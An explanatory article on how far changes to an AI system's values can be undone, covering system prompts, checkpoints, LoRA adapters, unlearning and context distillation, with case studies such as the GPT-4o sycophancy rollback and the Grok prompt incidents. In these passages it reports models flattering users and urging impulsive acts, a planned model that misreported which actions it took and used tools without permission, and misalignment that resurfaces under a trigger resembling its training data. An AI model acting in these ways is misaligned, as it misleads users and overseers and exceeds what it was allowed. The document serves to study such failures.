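# Which parts of an AI system's values can be rolled back

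## What does it mean to roll back an AI system's values?

In software, a rollback is a return to an earlier version after an update has gone wrong. Developers of AI chat assistants also use the word for undoing an update that changed how an assistant treats people, such as how readily it flatters them, what it refuses to help with, or whether it admits a mistake. Reinstalling the old version usually fixes an ordinary program. An AI system is harder to restore because its behavior depends on written instructions, the billions of numbers inside a neural network, the scoring models that guided its training, and the text from which it first learned. Developers can return some of these exactly to an earlier state but can only push others back toward it. The resulting system may then differ from the earlier one even if it passes every test the earlier one passed.

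### Values as patterns of behavior

For the purposes of a rollback, an AI system's values are stable tendencies in what it favors, refuses or pursues. Researchers measure these tendencies by behavior, and calling them values implies nothing about inner experience. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) similarly tells its annotators that values are "character traits or behaviors expressed in text", such as humor and honesty. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a related view in the philosophy of mind, narrow dispositionalism, which reduces beliefs and desires to dispositions to act and think in certain ways. The measurement doesn't depend on that view being right, because a developer who wants a less flattering assistant needs to know how often it flatters either way.

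A model's predictions of its own behavior are poor evidence of how it behaves, though asking is easier than testing. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran twelve models from six labs through nine behavioral evaluations, one of which counted how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. Predictions and behavior correlated at 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself did at least as well, at 0.28. The self-reports were also biased in the models' favor. For harmful behaviors, models predicted rates 0.15 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) for themselves than for a generic agent.

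A developer's statement of the values it intends a model to have does not establish which values the model actually has. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior, "an interface, not an implementation", and acknowledges that training can lag behind it. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values it intends for its Claude models, also warn that behavior may fall short of the document. The usual evidence of a model's values is therefore its behavior, but evaluations cover only a small fraction of the situations a deployed model will meet.

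### What each stage of training stores

A chat model begins as a neural network whose weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, encode nothing useful. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Few developers publish everything they keep from this stage, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full training sequence for a family of models with up to 32 billion weights. Pretraining the largest one on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), together with two shorter follow-up stages, took about 47 days, and the rest of training took about nine. Pretraining leaves the developer with the text and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different moments in training. No file lists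 the tendencies that the network picked up from the text, because they are stored in the weights, mixed in with what it learned about grammar and geography.

A checkpoint can hold the state of the optimizer as well as the model's weights. The optimizer is the program that calculates how far to move each weight during training, using running averages from recent steps. The experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) loaded both the weights and the optimizer's state to resume training an earlier Olmo model from step 1,907,359. Running the old model doesn't require the optimizer's state, but continuing its training as if the later steps had never happened does, along with the same data in the same order.

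The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these examples as ideal responses written by humans or by existing models. The stage leaves behind a file of examples and a new set of weights. Fine-tuning normally changes the weights set in pretraining, so the earlier values of those weights are lost unless someone kept the checkpoint. The exception is fine-tuning with an adapter, a small set of added weights that is trained while the original weights stay fixed.

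In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Some scores come from programs that can check the result, as with a mathematics problem, and others come from a second network called a reward model. OpenAI combines several reward signals, and their relative weighting shapes the model's final behavior. The reward model's weights are stored in a separate file and normally aren't used in later conversations, but its effects on the chat model remain in the chat model's own weights.

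Once the model is in service, its weights usually don't change. Each conversation starts with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company or its customer stores as plain text and places before the user's message. Separate programs called filters check the model's input and output. Many assistants also have a memory feature, which saves notes about a user in a database and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. OpenAI treats memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement as parts of the product, distinct from the model. They still affect the values a user encounters, and OpenAI has seen cases in which user memory made a model's flattery worse.

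### Three operations under one name

The simplest rollback is exact restoration, in which the developer restores the earlier weights and inputs so that the system is the same as before. OpenAI did this with the weights in April 2025, when it returned ChatGPT to a previous version of GPT-4o after an update had made it flatter users. Exact restoration is possible only if someone has saved the earlier state. According to Askell and colleagues, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it deploys for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them.

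Behavioral reversal trains the changed model further until it again passes the tests it passed before the change. The resulting weights differ from those of both the original and the faulty version, and any effect of the change that persists in them is called residue.

A developer may instead want to remove the influence of particular training data. This is the original meaning of unlearning, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word should keep it. Let D be the full training data and F the part to remove, called the forget set. The standard of comparison is a model trained from scratch on R, which is D without F. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so retraining would give a range of possible models. Unlearning is exact if its results follow the same probability distribution as that range. It is approximate if the two distributions differ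 by no more than a chosen tolerance τ:

Dist( L(Θ′), L(Θ_R) ) ≤ τ

Here Θ′ is the model after unlearning, Θ_R is a model retrained on R, L is the distribution of each, and Dist is the researcher's chosen distance measure.

Most of what researchers now call unlearning has a looser aim, such as training a model to refuse certain questions, lowering the probability of certain sentences, or scrambling the model's internal activity on certain topics. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which targets the influence of data on a model's weights, from suppression, which targets what appears in its outputs. A suppressed model may give no answer where a model retrained without the data would give a partly correct one, so the lack of an answer does not by itself show that the data's influence is gone.

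One family of methods comes close to the strict standard. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan et al., 2025) describes SISA, which divides the training data into portions and saves checkpoints during training. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer goes back to a checkpoint from before the unwanted data was used and retrains without it. The developer has to plan for this before training begins, so SISA cannot be added to an existing model. In one common case, though, restoring an earlier checkpoint is the same as strict unlearning. If the unwanted data came in the last fine-tune, the checkpoint from just before that fine-tune is already a model trained without it.

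The strict definition is hard to apply to values. A privacy request specifies which records to delete, but a request to make a model stop flattering people does not. Someone has to decide what counts as flattery before anyone can look for its source, a point Yoon and colleagues make about harmful behavior. Training examples also affect how a model behaves in other situations. A model that learned to praise bad poems may also praise bad business plans, and removing its ability to repeat the poems would not stop it from praising the plans.

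### Six tests of a clean rollback

A rollback is clean if it passes all of these:

1. On ordinary tests, the system behaves as it did before the change.
2. It also does so in contexts that resemble the unwanted training.
3. It does not relearn the unwanted behavior faster than an untouched model would learn it.
4. No trace of the change remains in its internals.
5. Nothing else was lost: no skill, no knowledge, no wanted behavior.
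6. No copies of the unwanted behavior survive in other models or in stored data.

Research on unlearning relies heavily on the first test. Yoon and colleagues found that the most common sign of success in that field is a model's failure to produce the old answer to a fixed set of questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that the second test can give a different result. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which produces emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behavior after training on a narrow set of bad examples), and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Harmful answers to ordinary questions almost vanished. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, like the bad training data, harmful answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, compared with none from the original model.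 That rate is low enough that a check of a hundred answers would more often than not find no harmful ones.

The third test requires a separate procedure, the relearning test. An experimenter briefly retrains the corrected model on the supposedly removed behavior and compares its progress with that of a model that never had the behavior. The idea comes from the psychology of memory, where Hermann Ebbinghaus observed that people relearn seemingly forgotten material faster than they first learned it, an effect known as savings.

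The reliability of the comparison depends on the untouched model. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) built a careful control using invented facts and a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. One version of the model learned a fact. A second saw the same names, possible answers and sentence forms, but never the fact. A third learned a wrong answer to the same question. All three then went through identical training on about 3,000 other facts, and Zhou retrained each on the original fact from a point where much of it had faded. Zhou measured the gain in log-odds, the logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by the combined probability of the other valid answers. Averaged over checks after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, the first version gained 0.177 more than the second. Zhou estimates the saving at about 18% of the updates needed to learn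 such a fact from nothing. Having learned a wrong answer gave no such advantage, so practice with the question alone does not explain the result. One weakness is that the first version had only partly forgotten the fact and so had a head start, though its advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this.

A network can seem from its behavior to have lost something it learned, while its internals and the speed at which it relearns show that traces remain. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, in imitation of children adopted abroad. After a switch from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about what the system scored on scrambled input. Accuracy on French reached 93.6%, against 93.7% for models that had only ever heard French, so ordinary performance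 in French didn't reveal the earlier German training. Yet the switched model's earliest layers still organized German speech more as a German model does, and it relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a French-only model needed. Much of this advantage disappeared when the experimenters exchanged those early layers with ones from a French-only model, which ties the faster relearning to the internal trace. Neither a language nor an invented fact is a value, so these two studies establish only that networks can keep such traces, not whether a tendency like flattery leaves them.

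*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports a similar gap between outputs and internals in unlearning, with most approximate methods leaving the supposedly deleted information recoverable from a model's middle layers even where tests of its outputs indicated success. The fourth test needs a sensible threshold, because some difference from the original is ordinary noise. Zhou found that two models with the same history, differing only in the random seed of their training, could give answers further apart than the margin he had set in advance for calling two models equivalent. An experimenter therefore has to measure that noise before calling any difference a trace.

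The fifth test often conflicts with the earlier ones. A simple way to remove unwanted text is to run training in reverse, lowering the probability of that text. Qiu and colleagues note that this often damages general ability, because much of any unwanted passage consists of ordinary words. The sixth test concerns things outside the model. Fine-tuning examples may come from existing models, so one model's habits can enter another's training data. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy.

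### An invented example

Suppose a writing school runs an assistant that comments on students' short stories. To keep students from giving up, the school adds a line to the system prompt asking for generous praise. Soon the assistant tells every student that their draft is ready to publish, so the school deletes the line.

A few months later the school fine-tunes the assistant on conversations that students rated highly. From these the model picks up the school's marking scheme, which is useful. It also becomes flattering again, since students tend to rate praise highly, and this time the flattery is in the weights. Before anyone notices, the school has used the assistant's comments to train a smaller model for phones. It can now restore the checkpoint from before the fine-tune, or keep the new model and train it further on frank comments. The results might look like this:

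| Test | Prompt line deleted | Checkpoint restored | Trained back on frank comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary behavior | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Similar contexts | Pass: no training took place | Pass | Fail: praise returns when a student mentions years of work on a story, as many did in the rated conversations |
| 3. Relearning | Pass: the weights never changed | Pass | Fail: 150 flattering examples bring the habit back, where the old checkpoint needs 200 |
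| 4. Internal traces | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 5. Nothing else lost | Pass | Fail: the marking scheme is gone | Pass |
| 6. No surviving copies | Fail: saved memory notes read "likes to hear that her work is ready" | Fail: the phone model still flatters | Fail: the phone model still flatters |

A school that checked only the first row would see no difference between the repairs. Which of the other rows matters most depends on what happens to the model next. If the school runs the assistant itself and never trains it again, a faster return under retraining may not matter, and keeping the marking scheme could be worth an occasional burst of praise. If the school plans to fine-tune the model again on student ratings, or gives the weights to other schools that will fine-tune it themselves, the third row matters most.

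## Does removing a system prompt or rewriting a policy undo its effect?

The writing school could undo its first mistake by deleting a line from the system prompt, because the line had never changed the assistant's weights. AI companies also adjust their own assistants through system prompts, and they revise longer documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Any of these texts is easy to withdraw, but that removes the behavior only if the model was given the text as input. If a developer has trained the model on the text, the effect is in the weights and remains after the text is withdrawn.

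### Why deleting a prompt restores the earlier behavior

A language model turns an input text into probabilities for possible replies. Let θ stand for the weights, s for the system prompt, x for the user's message and y for a reply. The model draws its reply from

p_θ(y | s, x)

which means the probability of y, given s and x, under the weights θ. Producing a reply uses θ but doesn't alter it. If a developer replaces prompt s₀ with s₁ and later puts s₀ back, every new conversation again draws from p_θ(y | s₀, x), exactly as before. Single replies may still differ, since most assistants pick their words partly at random, but they differed before the change too.

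This argument holds only if θ stays the same. If a company updates its model in the same week that it restores the old prompt, the new model may use that prompt differently. Unlearning, for instance, can leave a model unable to use facts that its prompt supplies. The argument also holds only if s includes every instruction that reaches the model, including any that other programs insert, and not just the file that the developer thinks of as the prompt.

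A prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can't remove anything from them. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes "hotfixes" in the 17,000-word system prompt for Anthropic's Claude, lines that patch problems found after release. Anthropic used one to tell the model, whose knowledge ended in October 2024, that Donald Trump was president. Without that line, the model would fall back on what it learned in training. In a later case, a developer prompt suppressed a model's habit of talking about goblins, which would likewise return if the prompt were removed.

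### The Grok incidents of 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. Grok's instructions went wrong three times in 2025.

In February, users found a line in Grok's publicly visible system prompt telling the bot to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that xAI "immediately reverted it" once users pointed it out. When Fortune questioned Grok for the article, the bot answered that Musk amplifies disinformation.

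Other observers saw a less complete recovery. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes answers that stayed softened after xAI removed the line. It also describes tests in April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation. xAI said the prompt had not changed. A deleted line cannot affect answers if the weights and the rest of the input are the same, so something else must have differed. The Decoder suggested fine-tuning or an adjustment of output probabilities, without direct evidence of either. People who see only the replies cannot tell an incomplete rollback from a second change.

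The May incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, when someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The bot then answered unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The remarks stopped within hours, and xAI restored the previous prompt. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub and promised stricter review and a round-the-clock monitoring team.

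On May 15, after those remarks had stopped, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suspected a side effect of the altered prompt, which had reportedly told the bot to be skeptical of mainstream narratives. By May 21, Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects. xAI had not said whether the two incidents were connected. If they were, some of the altered prompt may still have been reaching the model after the earlier remarks stopped.

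The July incident had a more complicated cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the bot reactivated a set of outdated instructions. Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In an apology reprinted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

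xAI found the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of a system and watching what changes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the three lines that the company blamed. One told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and another to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. Such a search is practical with a prompt because anyone can read the lines, and each trial needs only a fresh batch of replies. A fine-tune leaves no list of lines to test.

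xAI did not simply return to an earlier version in July, as it had in February and May. It removed the outdated code, rebuilt the system around it and published a new prompt. The new text told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume bias in the media and on X, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. Since this was a new prompt, there is no reason to expect Grok's behavior afterward to match its behavior in June.

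Outsiders can bring back old behavior by reusing saved prompts. Reporters at The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that, when asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok under the May 16 prompt said it couldn't answer without neutral statistics. Under a July prompt that asked for politically incorrect answers, it made a definite claim. This method reproduces the old behavior faithfully only if the API still runs the same weights.

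### What a deleted prompt leaves behind

The argument for exact reversal applies only to new conversations. In a conversation already under way, the input also contains the transcript so far, h, and the model wrote its part of h under the faulty prompt, s₁. Restoring s₀ changes the next reply's distribution from p_θ(y | s₁, h, x) to p_θ(y | s₀, h, x), so the faulty prompt now affects the reply only through h. For example, if a student's chat already contains five lavishly flattering replies, the sixth may well keep the tone, because the model is continuing a text in which the assistant flatters. Starting a new chat removes h and this effect.

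If the assistant has a memory feature, notes saved under the faulty prompt can carry its effects into a new chat, because the saved notes, m, are part of the input and the response is drawn from p_θ(y | s₀, m, x). The writing school's note that a student likes to hear that her work is ready is an example.

The effect of such a note depends on how the model treats it. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. The revised Spec also tells models to approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and not to infer such a wish from what they think a user wants to hear. These rules don't clearly settle how a model should treat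 the student's note, because it is evidence of a preference for flattery that the faulty prompt may have created.

Memory is stored text, so a developer can restore it exactly from a backup made before the prompt changed. Doing so erases every note saved since the backup, including accurate and useful ones, such as a note that the student has switched from short stories to a novel. Deleting only the notes affected by the prompt would keep the useful ones, but it requires a record of which prompt was in use when the system saved each note. Someone must then decide which notes describe the user and which reflect the prompt's effect on the conversation.

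Replies that have left the system are harder to take back. After the May incident someone deleted many of Grok's posts from X, but news outlets had already published screenshots. Days after xAI removed the faulty instructions behind Grok's July posts, its newer model, Grok 4, was searching the web when users asked for its surname and finding a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Willison quotes xAI's explanation and its remedy, another prompt change that told the model to base its responses on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok", Musk or xAI. One model's output had changed another's behavior through web search, without any training.

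### How training turns a prompt into weights

A developer may also collect replies written under a prompt and train a model on them. This puts the prompt's effect into the weights, even if no one intended it. A technique called context distillation does this on purpose.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation to avoid carrying a long prompt, which takes up space in the model's limited input and uses computation. The prompt contained fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved as its developers wanted, according to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024). Fine-tuning on a prompt's text is not enough to reproduce its effect. A model that has just read the numbers up to 63 predicts 64 next, but the 2021 paper points out that a model fine-tuned on that sequence doesn't predict 64 at the start of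 a fresh input. Context distillation instead trains the model to match the probabilities it produces when the prompt is present.

It needs two copies of the same model. The teacher sees the prompt s and a user's message x. The student sees only x. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities for each reply closer to the teacher's. In the form given in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), with the symbols used above, training minimizes

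L(θ′) = E_x [ D_KL( p_θ(y | s, x) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) ) ]

Here θ is the teacher's fixed weights and θ′ the student's changing ones. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero when they match. E_x is the average over messages. Both copies start with the same weights, as *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) stresses, so the student learns from the difference between the two copies' inputs.

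The method works for prompts about values as well as for task instructions. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trained a medical system prompt and a safety system prompt into four Qwen and Llama models with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights. The safety material came from collections of tweets and hate speech. The on-policy version, in which the student learns from its own replies, beat the older off-policy version both on held-out questions and on an unrelated test of instruction following.

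After successful distillation, the student's distribution p_θ′(y | x) is close to the prompted teacher's, p_θ(y | s, x). The student produces the behavior without s, so deleting s has no effect, and an auditor who reads the student's system prompt will find no sign of the instruction. Adding an opposite instruction may cancel the behavior on ordinary questions, but restoring the original model requires the saved weights θ. The student may also differ from the prompted teacher on messages unlike those in training, since the loss compares them only on the training messages.

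### Constitutions and model specifications

A written policy can affect a trained model in the same ways, when someone includes it in the input or uses it in training. A policy pasted into a system prompt can be rolled back like any other prompt. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies affect their models mostly through training, and the two companies describe that process differently.

OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, as a public statement of the behavior it trains toward and tests for. It usually aims the text up to three months ahead of its current models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October 2026 revision, which reorganizes the document around values such as faithfulness to human intent. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the company said at the time that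 its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and that it was testing new ways to teach the values. Publishing the new text had not by itself produced the new behavior. Restoring the old text would likewise leave in place whatever later training teaches.

OpenAI's tests show that its models comply with the same Spec at different rates. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%. OpenAI attributes a small part of the trend to measuring older models against more recent policies. This matters for rollbacks because rewriting the Spec can change a model's score without changing its replies.

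Deleting a rule may also have no effect because something else produces the same behavior. OpenAI once advised its models in the Spec to show their work before answering hard calculations. Its newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, so they would presumably continue without the advice. The October revision removed most of the detailed style rules, but any model OpenAI had already trained on them keeps the resulting style until further training or a prompt changes it.

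Anthropic uses its constitution more directly in training. The 2023 version was a list of principles from sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. *Anthropic unveils new constitution for Claude emphasizing understanding over rule following* reports that Claude used these principles during training to critique and revise its own responses. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a long explanation, written primarily for Claude, of the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic uses this document at various stages of training. Claude generates training material from it, including conversations where the document might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of responses. Anthropic can use all of these to train later versions of Claude.

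If Anthropic went back to the 2023 list, models trained on the 2026 document would behave as before, since their weights would be unchanged. A new model could follow the old list, but only if Anthropic also set aside the conversations and rankings made from the newer document. Anthropic would also have to consider which model should produce the replacements, because a Claude model trained on the 2026 document might pass on some of its tendencies.

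The text would also remain in circulation. Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document and discussion of it will spread through future training data and that no one can cleanly filter them out, so later models from Anthropic and other companies will know about any change. He is probably right that the text will persist, since Anthropic has released it for anyone to copy. But a model can know what a withdrawn constitution required without acting on it, just as it can describe a religion's rules without following them. Whether training on the text shifts a model's values is a question about pretraining.

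### Filters and other additions outside the weights

A filter can be undone much as a prompt can. An output filter replaces the model's output with a filtered version, and switching the filter off shows the user the original output again. Some filters are trained networks, and returning to an earlier version of one requires a saved copy of its weights.

Developers can also alter a model's internal activity while it runs. For Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration described in Platformer, Anthropic amplified the parts of the network that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything, even a question about how to spend $10. Turning off the amplification restores the ordinary model because the weights stay the same.

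As with prompts, the exception is anything recorded while the addition was active. If a company trains its next model on conversations from that period, the model learns from the filtered or altered replies, and removing the addition later won't change what it learned.

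## What does restoring saved weights or detaching an adapter recover?

When training has put an unwanted behavior into a model's weights, the surest remedy is to restore a checkpoint saved before that training. Given the same input, the restored model behaves as it did when it was saved. This works however large the change was, and nobody needs to understand what went wrong inside the network.

### What a checkpoint restores

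A developer can restore a checkpoint only if someone kept it, and checkpoints of large models take up a lot of storage. One copy of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, takes up about 350 gigabytes (Hu, Shen and colleagues, *LoRA*, 2021). The developer must also know roughly when the fault began. Suppose it saved the weights θ₀ at launch and θ₁, θ₂ and so on after each update. If update k introduced the fault, the right checkpoint is θₖ₋₁, and restoring it discards update k and every improvement made since.

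If the behavior appeared at one update and stayed, the developer can find k quickly by testing the middle checkpoint, ruling out half of the updates, and repeating. Finding k among 64 updates takes six tests. The search requires a test that detects the behavior, and it gives no clear answer if the behavior grew a little with each update. In that case, the developer has to decide how much of the behavior to accept to keep the improvements from the same updates.

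### Two reversals at OpenAI

The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025 was an easy case because OpenAI had the previous version and the trouble followed a single update. OpenAI makes such an update by testing many small training adjustments separately and then combining them in one model. This one combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

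Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). User ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

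OpenAI had some warning before launch, because expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Automated behavioral tests looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch tracked sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results than to the testers' concerns and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of approval that the new training had rewarded.

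OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday, April 28, it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

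Restoring the old weights also restored any faults they had. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, not as free of sycophancy, and was already testing further fixes. The rollback removed the update's gains from memory and fresher data along with the flattery. It did not necessarily return parts of the system outside the weights to their earlier state. OpenAI planned to refine its system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, so users could get the old weights with new instructions. The rollback also did not change the ratings-based reward signal, which could shape the next update in the same way unless OpenAI changed how it used feedback.

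After the episode, OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems, including deception, as grounds for blocking a launch. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). The model was less prone to laziness but had become worse in two other ways. It wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and persisting when it gets difficult.

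Cancelling a release leaves little to clean up, because the public has no conversations with the new model, memory notes from it or copies of it. Users keep the models they already have. As with restoring a checkpoint, the developer loses improvements along with faults, and OpenAI gave up the gain in persistence to avoid the regressions. Cancelling also works only for faults that the developer recognizes before launch, which OpenAI failed to do in April 2025.

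### Keeping a fine-tune separate with an adapter

A developer who may want to undo a fine-tune can keep it apart from the original weights from the start. The best-known way is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices, and each layer multiplies its input by them. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

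W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, called the rank, is small. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, B and A each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, or 131,072 together, while W₀ holds 16,777,216, which is 128 times as many. B starts at zero, so the adapter BA changes nothing at first. Training then adjusts only B and A, so the developer can undo the fine-tune by leaving out BA and running the model on W₀ again.

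Small adapters take up little storage, which makes it practical to keep every version of a model. In one GPT-3 setup, Hu and colleagues used an adapter method called LoRA to shrink the file for a fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions of the model would then need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared original, instead of 35 terabytes. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the tasks they tried, which included classifying sentences and summarizing conversations. Those results don't show whether an adapter can change a model's values as well as full fine-tuning can.

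Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, set out to measure the difference between removable and ordinary changes. In his design, which he calls reversible behavioral learning, every new behavior sits in a removable adapter and the core weights never change. He scores a rollback by a recoverability factor:

RF = 1 − D_KL(f₀ ‖ f_rec) / D_KL(f₀ ‖ f_adapt)

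Here f₀ is the original model, f_adapt the changed model and f_rec the model after rollback. D_KL measures how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. In tests on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, removing the adapter scored 1, with a remaining divergence below 0.000001. Rollback after direct changes to the core weights scored 0.

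The contrast is less informative than it looks because Konduru kept no copy of the core weights in the second condition. The score of 0 follows from that setup, and restoring a saved checkpoint would also have scored 1. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. One table gives ordinary weight changes a recoverability of 0, while another gives them 30%, 40% and 10% for models of three sizes. The description of the experiment omits the largest model. The exact recovery is believable mainly because, arithmetically, leaving out BA gives back the original weights.

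Detaching an adapter also removes everything in it. If the writing school had put its fine-tune in an adapter, detaching it would remove both the flattery and the marking scheme. Training a separate adapter for each purpose helps, as long as the adapters don't depend on each other. If the school trained the marking adapter while the flattering one was active, removing the flattering one would leave the base model with only the marking adapter, a combination that nobody had trained or tested.

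### When removing an adapter no longer restores the original

Running an adapter separately can slow a model's replies, so developers often merge it by adding its update, BA, to the original weights, W₀, and storing the sum as a single matrix. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA then recovers W₀, but rounding can make the recovery inexact. The 16-bit number format bf16, common for model weights, has no value between 1 and 1.0078125. If an adapter adds 0.003 to a weight of 1, the sum rounds back to 1, so the merge leaves the weight unchanged. Subtracting 0.003 later gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.99609375 instead of the original 1.

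A user on the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, merged a 32-bit adapter into a bf16 model and found that only about 10% of the numbers in the model's final output vector stayed identical (*Model merging leads to different output*). Someone replied that some loss of precision is inevitable, and that it is worse for models stored at 4 bits per weight than at 8. Subtracting the adapter again would involve the same kind of rounding, though the user only compared the model before and after merging and did not test a restored original.

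Restoring W₀ from a saved file avoids the problem because it requires no subtraction. Hugging Face's manual page for its adapter software, *LoRA*, warns users to keep this in mind when choosing a merge command, because one command keeps what they need to unmerge the adapter later and another does not keep the adapter in memory. The page also lists variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, that alter the base weights before training begins. Removing the adapter from these variants leaves the altered weights in place, so only the original file restores the model.

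Subtracting a merged adapter does not restore the original weights if the model was trained further after the merge. If that training adds a change Δ, the weights become W₀ + BA + Δ, and subtracting BA leaves W₀ + Δ, even though the model learned Δ with BA in place. Suppose the school merged a flattering adapter and then trained the model on frank comments to reduce the flattery. Subtracting the adapter would remove the flattery but keep the change meant to offset it, and the assistant might become harsher than it had ever been.

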